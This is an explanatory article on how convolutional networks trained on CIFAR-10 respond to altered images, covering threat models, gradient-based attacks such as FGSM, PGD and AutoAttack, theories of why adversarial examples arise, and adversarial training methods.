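# How convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 cope with images altered by people and by optimisation

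## The images, the networks and how a drop in accuracy is measured

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one category on a fixed list. Convolutional neural networks, the usual classifiers for photographs, label almost all of its unaltered test images correctly. But they can mislabel most or even all of those images after changes that leave the subject easy for a person to recognise. The measured drop in accuracy depends on the change, on how a person or an optimisation algorithm chose it, and on how the tester counts failures.

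*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives three reasons for studying such failures: to stop real attackers, to estimate the worst a system might do in ordinary use, and to measure how far machine vision still is from human vision. Few people would gain from a mislabelled CIFAR-10 image, so the second and third reasons probably matter most for this dataset.

### The dataset and the networks

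Each CIFAR-10 image measures 32 by 32 pixels. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. One percentage point of accuracy is therefore 100 test images, and random guessing would score about 10%. The classes do not overlap. "Truck" covers only big trucks, and pickup trucks are in neither the truck class nor the automobile class.

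Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took the CIFAR-10 images from a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. The UCI Machine Learning Repository dates CIFAR-10 to 2009 and notes that the larger collection was retracted because pictures gathered from the web may contain sensitive information. CIFAR-10 remained in use after the retraction.

A convolutional network turns the 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The basic operation slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the kernel's pattern. A 3×3 kernel on a colour image has 27 weights, which stay the same at every position, so a kernel that detects an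 edge in one corner can detect it anywhere in the image. Later layers do the same to the feature maps of earlier ones, with a simple non-linear function in between. Training sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the deeper one had the higher error, even on its own training images. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had copied their input, but training did not find that solution. Their remedy, the residual network or ResNet, adds a shortcut around each block of a few layers. If x is the input to a block and F(x) is what its layers compute, the block's output is F(x) + x, so the block only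 has to push F towards zero to copy its input.

A wide residual network, or WideResNet, has fewer layers than the deepest ResNets and more feature maps in each. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) arranges the blocks in three groups, which work on grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. The original thin design has 16, 32 and 64 feature maps in these groups, and the width factor multiplies all three. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers and a width factor of 10, which gives 160, 320 and 640 feature maps. It has 36.5 million weights and reached an error of 4.17% on CIFAR-10. Much of the work on altered images uses wide residual networks.

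### Four origins of an altered image

An alteration can come about in four ways:

- A person draws on one image with a pen or changes it in an editor (a hand-drawn change).
- A person writes a rule, such as a blur or a rotation, and a computer applies it to every image at fixed or random settings (a hand-designed change).
- A person writes the rule, and a search tries its settings on each image and keeps the most harmful one.
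- A search sets every pixel value freely, within a limit on the total change.

"Human-made" describes the drawing and the rule at fixed or random settings. It only partly describes a searched rule, where a person chose to allow rotation but a search found the angle for each image, such as 22 degrees to the left for one frog. Researchers call changes found by either kind of search "optimised". Most work on CIFAR-10 deals with rules and searches, and few studies have collected images that people altered one at a time.

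The standard example of altering images by rules rather than by a search is Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote 15 corruptions, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity, and released a CIFAR-10 version. The corruptions do not depend on the network being tested, so every network is tested on the same images.

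Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used a searched rule for rotations and shifts in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. Trying 31 angles and 5 positions along each axis gave 775 settings per image, few enough to test every one. They also used worst-of-k, a method that needs less computation. It draws k random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst. With k = 1 this is a random rule, and as k grows it approaches the full search, so the difference between a hand-designed change and an optimised one is a matter of degree.

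Alterations of all four origins start from a given test image and must leave its subject intact. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls such a change a "content-preserving perturbation" and describes it as only one of the possible kinds of attack. An attacker with more freedom could submit any picture of a cat, for example, or any input at all.

### Threat models and the size of a change

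A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues point out that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. In most CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker's goal is to make the network give any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

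An attacker with white-box access has the complete network, including its weights. Training requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, and the same calculation gives the derivative with respect to each pixel value, so the attacker can compute which way to change each value. An attacker with black-box access does not have the weights and may only be able to submit images and see the scores, or just the winning class. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" extreme, with no knowledge and no direct access, and describes white-box access as the most common setting for evaluation. A person who draws on a photograph without running the network is in effect a no-box attacker.

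In white-box testing, the attacker has the network's weights, which few real attackers do. The argument for it comes from the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A network that withstands white-box attackers also withstands weaker ones, but testing only against weaker attackers can miss vulnerabilities to white-box ones.

What the attacker may do is usually a limit on size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three common measures, all of which compare the altered image with the original value by value:

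- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them, take the root.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that differ at all. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, whether one or all three of its values have changed.

The limit is called the budget, written ε. Papers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so the common ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 appears as 8/255, which is 8 levels on the original scale. A value of 120 may change to anything between 112 and 128, and every other value in the image may also change by up to 8, independently of the rest. A value of 3 may only change to between 0 and 11, because values cannot go below 0.

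If values must be whole numbers, a colour value of 120 has 17 permitted levels. An image whose 3,072 values each have 17 options has 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Nobody can test them all, but Engstrom and colleagues could test all 775 of their rotations and shifts.

A change can be small by one of the three measures and large by another. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8 levels adds a faint grain to the whole picture and gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1.73, though it adds only one bright dot. *RobustBench*, a standard benchmark for robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which rules out both changes. A slight rotation can be large by all three measures, because most pixels take on a neighbour's colour, but a person barely notices it.

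So a budget is a rough stand-in for "a person would still give the same label", and researchers know this. Carlini and colleagues defend it on the narrower grounds that it is precise enough to test and that a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models.

### Average case and worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Perturbed accuracy is the share it labels correctly after an alteration of any kind. Robust accuracy is the share of images for which its label is correct under every change the threat model allows.

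The same network and the same changes can give very different figures. Suppose a tester has ten images and five rotations, and the network labels nine of the ten correctly before any rotation. (The numbers are invented.)

| Images | −30° | −15° | +5° | +15° | +30° | Correct at all five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | wrong | right | right | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right | right | no |
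| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 5 | right | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 6 to 9 | right | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| Number correct | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Of the 50 answers, 40 are right, so a rotation drawn at random gives an average accuracy of 80%. The worst single rotation, −30°, gives 70%. A search that can choose a different rotation for each image lowers accuracy to 40%, because one failure is enough to count an image as wrong and five of the nine good images have one. Adding a sixth rotation could raise or lower the average, but it could only lower the 40% or leave it unchanged.

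Hendrycks and Dietterich express the distinction in formulas. Let f be the network, x an image and y its correct label. They define corruption robustness as the average, over corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y, and adversarial robustness as the minimum, over small changes δ, of the probability that f(x + δ) = y. Read literally, the second formula applies the same δ to every image, as the 70% in the table does. Croce and colleagues define adversarial robustness as the fraction of images for which f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ, which corresponds to the 40%.

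The gap between random noise and deliberate attack is far wider in real networks. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a standard ResNet-18, trained with no defence, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.85%. When they added random noise of up to 0.03 (just under 8 levels) to every value, the network still correctly labelled 97.64% of the images it had labelled correctly before, or about 92.6% of the whole test set. Under AutoAttack, the usual set of four attacks, accuracy was 0.0%. Even random noise four times as large left the correct label in place 47.07% of the time. Harmful changes evidently exist near every test image, but they are so rare among all possible changes that random noise seldom produces one.

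Random testing is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

With 17 to the power of 3,072 candidate changes, an attack can miss a harmful one, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, but Croce and colleagues leave them out of their benchmark because these bounds are often well below the true figure. An average over random changes is much easier to estimate precisely, and a few hundred or a few thousand samples are usually enough.

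### The accuracy gap and the clean-accuracy cost

The accuracy gap is a network's clean accuracy minus its own perturbed accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a WideResNet-94-16 on attacked images. The network correctly labels 93.68% of unaltered test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a gap of 19.97 points. Of the 10,000 test images, it mislabels 632 without the attack and another 1,997 with it.

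That network ranks first on the RobustBench leaderboard for this threat model. A standard WideResNet-28-10 ranks last, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, a gap of 94.78 points.

The gap needs to be read alongside the clean accuracy, because a network that does poorly on unaltered images can also have a small gap. A five-layer network on the same leaderboard labels just 44.73% of the unaltered images correctly, so its accuracy has little room to fall. Its gap is only 12.09 points, well below that of the WideResNet-94-16.

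The clean-accuracy loss is a standard network's accuracy on unaltered images minus that of a robustly trained network. For the first and last entries on the leaderboard, it is 94.78 − 93.68, or 1.10 points. That probably understates the loss from robust training, since the robust network is much larger and had 300 million extra synthetic training images. Zhang and colleagues used the same architecture, ResNet-18, for both networks. Clean accuracy was 94.85% after ordinary training and 83.83% after a common form of adversarial training, in which the network learns from images attacked afresh at each step, a loss of 11.02 points.

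## Noise computed from the network's own gradients

The standard WideResNet-28-10 at the bottom of the RobustBench leaderboard falls from 94.78% accuracy to zero when AutoAttack may change each colour value by up to 8 levels. Other standard networks do about as badly. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), a variant of AutoAttack reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.17% to 0.31%.

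Most of these attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list of 3,072 derivatives, one per colour value. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose such a classifier answers "cat" when the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise, and one picture of a cat has a total of 2.0. Colour values run from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the limits at black and white.)

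Lowering a value that has a positive weight, or raising one that has a negative weight, reduces the total by 0.031 × 0.05, or about 0.0016. One such change is negligible, but the attacker can make 3,072 of them. Together they reduce the total by 4.82, to −2.82, and the answer becomes "dog". Changing each value by 4 levels would have been enough.

If the attacker picks the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the changes cancel out:

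| Colour values changed | Shift when the attacker chooses every direction | Typical shift when the directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 3,072 | 4.82 | 0.087 |

The chosen shift grows in proportion to the number of values, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the chosen shift as εmn, where ε is the budget, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The budget does not depend on the image's size.

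A deep network is not linear. Close to any one image, though, a linear function approximates its loss, with the gradient in the role of the weights. The fast gradient sign method treats this approximation as if it held across the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓJ the gradient. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each derivative, and moves every colour value by the full ε in that direction. The sizes of the derivatives do not matter, because an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each value separately.

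Goodfellow and colleagues used the method on a convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10. The network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Their ε was 0.1, but they had rescaled the image values, so it is not directly comparable with 8/255.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The gradient at the original image may be a poor guide 8 levels away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

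xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget. On CIFAR-10 they set ε to 8 levels and α to 2, with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. For a colour value of 120, a run might go like this:

1. The attack adds a random amount between −8 and +8 to every value. This one becomes 125.
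2. The derivative for this value is positive, so the value rises by 2, to 127.
3. The derivative is still positive, and another step would give 129. The limit is 128, so the projection sets the value to 128.
4. Meanwhile the other 3,071 values have changed too, and the derivative for this one is now negative. The value falls to 126.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks all the pixel changes by the same factor if their ℓ2 norm exceeds the budget.

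PGD starts from a random point, so repeated runs can give different results. Mądry and colleagues ran it 100,000 times on each of several images. For each image, the runs ended at altered versions that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find versions with much higher loss than PGD does.

On a standard network, the extra steps make a large difference. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) reports that one ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 92.70% on unaltered images, 27.50% under the fast gradient sign method and 0.82% under 20 steps of PGD.

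### The Carlini–Wagner loss

PGD can be set to increase any loss, and the choice of loss affects the result. The usual choice is cross-entropy. The network turns its ten scores z into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

This loss fails when the network is extremely confident. Suppose the correct class has a score of 40 and every other class has 10. Then p differs from 1 by less than a trillionth, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the difference away. Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the computed gradient can then be exactly zero. PGD has no direction to follow and may leave the image unchanged, even if the network would misclassify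 a nearby image.

Carlini and Wagner's loss uses the scores directly:

CW = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class)

In the example it is 10 − 40 = −30. It becomes positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest score, and the network's confidence alone does not make its gradient vanish.

The benefit of attacking with the Carlini–Wagner loss instead of cross-entropy varies by network. Mądry and colleagues tested both losses on an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy was 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy and 46.8% after 30 steps with Carlini–Wagner, so changing the loss did not strengthen the attack. Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks that other researchers had trained for robustness, on several datasets. With their most successful PGD settings, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under Carlini–Wagner.

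### AutoAttack's four parts

With PGD, the tester has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four attacks are forms of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, each large enough to cross the whole permitted range of a colour value. Over 100 steps, it checks its progress at shrinking intervals, after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It does the same if the step size has stayed constant and the highest loss has not risen. Each step also keeps part of the previous one, which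 smooths the path.

One form of Auto-PGD tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, and the other tries to increase the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, where logits are the network's scores for each class. The basic version of the DLR loss is the Carlini–Wagner loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 40 and the next two score 10 and 5, the DLR loss is −30/35, or about −0.86. Dividing all the scores by ten doesn't change the network's answers or the DLR loss, but it changes the Carlini–Wagner loss from −30 to −3. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss and tries each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

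FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, rather than the highest loss within the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. AutoAttack again tries all nine wrong classes as targets.

Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses no gradients, so it can succeed where the gradients are useless. It makes random changes to an image, checks the network's scores after each one, and keeps the change if it helps. It may query the network up to 5,000 times per image.

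The reason for running all four attacks is clearest on unusual networks. These are Croce and Hein's results for four such networks, each built or trained to resist attack and identified by its clean accuracy. All figures are percentages of images still labelled correctly.

| Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
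| 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The network in the top row kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone, but its robust accuracy was zero. For the network in the bottom row, FAB found no harmful changes, while Square Attack lowered its accuracy more than any gradient-based attack did. This suggests gradient masking, where harmful changes exist but the network's gradients don't lead attacks to them. The network with 92.80% clean accuracy has a combined figure lower than its accuracy under any single attack, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

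Plain PGD already reduces a standard network's accuracy to nearly zero, so AutoAttack is useful mainly for comparing networks that resist simpler attacks.

### Random noise of the same size

Random noise does far less damage than computed noise of the same size. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) measures the difference on a standard ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 94.38%. The network's average accuracy was 91.31% on 100 noisy copies of each test image, made by moving every colour value by a random amount of up to 8/255. PGD with the same budget reduced accuracy to 1.25%.

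The comparison slightly favours the attack, because PGD can change pixels by the full 8 levels, while most random changes are smaller. But the random changes average about 4 levels, and a factor of two in size is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference in damage.

For 79.17% of the test set, at least 99% of the random draws left the label correct, though a few images could be more fragile than the average indicates.

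Training on random noise does not help against noise computed from the network's gradients. The ResNet-18 trained on randomly perturbed images had an accuracy of 1.08% under PGD. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* proposes a training method that concentrates on the more harmful random draws. This method raised the share of images that withstand 99% of draws to 88.55%, but accuracy under PGD was just 0.71%. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that, for networks that separate two CIFAR-10 classes, training with random noise had little effect on how many images an attacker could cause to be misclassified, although the average successful attack had to be somewhat larger.

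### Are the networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks being too linear. Designers choose simple, nearly linear components because they are easier to train. In a nearly linear function, thousands of small changes can add up, as they do in the cat-and-dog example. This also explains why random noise is weak, since its effects on the total mostly cancel.

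Comparing the fast gradient sign method with PGD also tests this explanation. If the loss were exactly linear across the budget, the fast gradient sign method would find the worst permitted image in one step, and PGD could not improve on it. On the ResNet-50 described above, one step removed 65.20 points of accuracy and 20 steps removed 91.88. A linear approximation therefore accounts for most of the lost accuracy, but the rest depends on how the gradient changes along the path. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is often linear enough at smaller budgets for the two methods to find similar images. At larger budgets, they also found harmful changes that pointed partly against the original gradient, which would lower the loss if it were linear.

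Near-linearity also does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit in this way. Adversarial training makes a network with the same components much harder to attack, so the components cannot be the whole cause.

### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in the training data. Photographs of cats may share faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label "cat". Training reinforces any predictive pattern, so a network learns these along with ears and tails. An attacker can then replace the faint cat pattern with a faint dog pattern without changing the ears or tail.

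Their definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that f tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average of y · f(x + δ) is still positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for each image. The faint patterns would be useful but non-robust.

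To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled the CIFAR-10 training set:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say cat.
2. Use a standard network's gradients to add a small change that makes the network answer "cat".
3. Label the altered image "cat", though to a person it still shows a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on nothing but these images and labels.
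5. Test the new network on the original, unaltered test images with their true labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the added changes were meaningless quirks of the network that produced them, the new network should learn nothing useful and score about 10%. It scored 63.3% when the targets were random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

The small changes might also have made the dogs look very slightly more like cats in ordinary, visible ways. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment chooses the targets by a fixed rule, so that every dog becomes a cat, for example, and every cat becomes some other class. In its training images, visible shapes predict the new labels perfectly, so a network that relied on them would call every test dog a cat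 and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the added changes.

A companion experiment supports the claim that the data matter. The researchers rebuilt each training image to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When they rebuilt the images from a standard network's features instead, the trained network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

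Preetum Nakkiran constructed image changes that caused errors but could not teach a new network to classify, so at least some attacks do not use predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that predictive patterns are one sufficient cause of the errors. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the exceptions "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

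*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a network trained on the patterns alone learns worse general representations than it would from an image's natural features. This narrows the claim that the patterns are useful, but does not contradict the 43.7%, which concerns classification.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) instead disputes that the patterns are alien to people. It hypothesises that many of them are small pieces of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, that are easy to disturb. The relabelling results are compatible with both this view and the original one, because they show that the changes carry predictive information but not what that information looks like. Testing whether people can see it requires a separate experiment.

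The two explanations fit together fairly well. Predictive patterns explain why the network is sensitive in certain directions, and near-linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes in those directions can add up to outweigh everything else in the picture.

### Attacks that transfer to other networks

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can train a substitute, compute the noise from the substitute's gradients, and submit the altered images to the target network. This often works, even when the two networks differ in design.

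Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so noise in one direction fools them all. They tested this on handwritten digits by computing noise on a deep network and showing the altered images to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to predictive patterns that networks share. They trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Noise computed on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. This result fits their explanation, though five designs are a small sample.

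How well noise computed on one network fools another depends heavily on how the first network was trained. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Noise from seven steps of PGD on the network itself reduced this to 50.0%. Noise from a second copy, trained the same way from a different random initialisation, reduced it to 64.2%, and noise from a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%.

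## Networks trained on attacked images

Nearly every network that now scores well on robust accuracy depends on some version of the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues used.

RobustBench retests published networks with AutoAttack, which makes results from different years comparable. These are the main advances at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Published | Main change | Network | Robust accuracy |
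|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training on images attacked with PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | The TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% |
| 2019 | 500,000 extra photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network, also with extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images, with network and data sizes guided by scaling laws | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |

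Only the last row is still a leading result. The others are history, but they show which changes helped.

### The objective and one training step

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where f_θ is the network, L the loss, x a training image, y its label and δ the change to the image. The expression in brackets is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause on one image. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst losses.

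The linear cat-and-dog classifier described earlier shows why this objective favours ignoring weak evidence. Its total for the cat picture was 2.0, and an attack could lower that by 4.82, the budget times the summed sizes of all 3,072 weights. Suppose that 300 of the colour values supply 1.5 of the 2.0 (another invented figure). If training sets all the other weights to zero, the classifier loses some genuine evidence and the total drops to 1.5, but an attack can now lower it by only 0.47, so the answer stays "cat".

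For a deep network there is no such simple formula for the worst change, so training uses PGD to search for it. With typical current settings, one step of the basic method goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images with their labels.
2. Add a random change of up to 8 levels to every colour value.
3. Keep the weights fixed and take ten PGD steps of 2 levels each to raise the loss on each image.
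4. Run the attacked images through the network and compute the loss against the original labels. An attacked cat still has the label "cat".
5. Compute the derivative of this loss with respect to each weight, and move the weights slightly to lower the loss.
6. Discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

The attack has to start again each time because the weights keep changing, and noise computed for an earlier version of the network may not work against the current one.

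Bartoldson and colleagues measure the computation used in adversarial training in forward passes, where one pass means running the network once on a batch. An ordinary training step takes about 3 passes, 1 to compute the loss and the equivalent of 2 to compute the derivatives. Their adversarial step takes about 27, including 21 to compute the attack, so it uses about nine times as much computation.

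PGD can also miss the worst change, in which case the loss in step 4 is lower than the true maximum. Training can therefore lower the measured loss either by making the network robust or by making harmful changes hard for PGD to find.

### TRADES and its weight β

The basic method trains only on attacked images. TRADES, a method from 2019, uses each image in both its unaltered and its attacked form. Its loss is

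CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

CE is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's ten probabilities for the attacked image x′ differ from its probabilities for x. The attack searches for the x′ within the budget that maximises this difference. The CE term favours correct answers on ordinary images, the KL term favours answers that stay the same under attack, and the weight β sets the balance between them.

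Consider two invented networks that must choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of a cat:

| | Probability of "cat", unaltered | Probability of "cat", attacked | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| Network B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

At β = 1, training would slightly favour A, which is more confident but easier to disturb. At β = 5, it would strongly favour B.

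A higher β does not always make a network more robust. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied β for a vision transformer. This type of network divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other instead of sliding kernels across the image. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% with β = 6. For WideResNets, earlier work had found β = 5 best, and Bartoldson and colleagues used that value.

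TRADES raised robust accuracy by 9 points over the 2018 network with the same architecture, although it used a very slightly smaller budget (0.031, or about 7.9/255). The new loss may not account for the whole gain. RobustBench also lists a WideResNet-34-20 at 53.42%, from a 2020 paper on overfitting that used the basic method and stopped training early. That network is wider, so the comparison is not exact, but when training stops evidently matters a great deal.

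### Robust overfitting and the need for more images

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes robust overfitting as a fall in robust accuracy on the test images while the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady. Someone who watched only the loss and the clean accuracy would not notice it.

The likely cause is a shortage of images. A robust network has to give the right answer for every permitted version of an image, which is much more to learn than one answer per image. A large network trained for a hundred or more passes through the same 50,000 photographs can learn to resist attacks on those photographs in ways that do not carry over to new ones. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem as robust accuracy on the training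 images minus robust accuracy on the test images. In one comparison, on a WideResNet-34-10 trained without data augmentation, the paper's method reduced this difference from 6.30 to 3.03 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.48% to 56.20%.

The simplest remedy is to hold some images out of training, attack them after every pass, and keep the weights that classify them most accurately. Another is to train on more images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 unlabelled photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. They labelled the photographs with a standard network, then added them to the original set for adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose to 59.53%, even though some of the automatic labels must have been wrong.

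In 2020, Gowal and colleagues combined extra photographs with a much larger network and several smaller improvements, such as averaging the weights during training. On RobustBench, with the extra photographs, their WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76% and their larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.87%, so the increase in size added 3.11 points. Without the extra photographs, the larger network reached 57.14%, which is 8.73 points lower.

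Progress without extra images has been slow since then. The best network on RobustBench trained without extra or generated images has a robust accuracy of 58.09%, less than a percentage point above the 2020 figure.

### Why generated images help

The later gains came mostly from training on images generated by diffusion models. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It produces a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. The diffusion models behind these results learned from CIFAR-10's own training images, so the method needs no additional photographs.

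Four results for WideResNet-70-16 show how much this helped:

| Training images in addition to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (2020) | 57.14% |
| Extra photographs (2020) | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated images (2021) | 66.10% |
| 50 million images from a better diffusion model (2023) | 70.69% |

By 2021, generated images were about as useful as the extra photographs. In 2023, half as many images from a better generator added more than 4 points, though other training settings had also changed.

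A generator trained on 50,000 photographs can supply something that the photographs do not. The usual explanation is that it combines shapes, colours and backgrounds in new ways that still look like CIFAR-10 images. A classifier that sees each picture only once or a few times also gains little by memorising it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on generated images alone, and it reached 71.7%, above the 2023 record.

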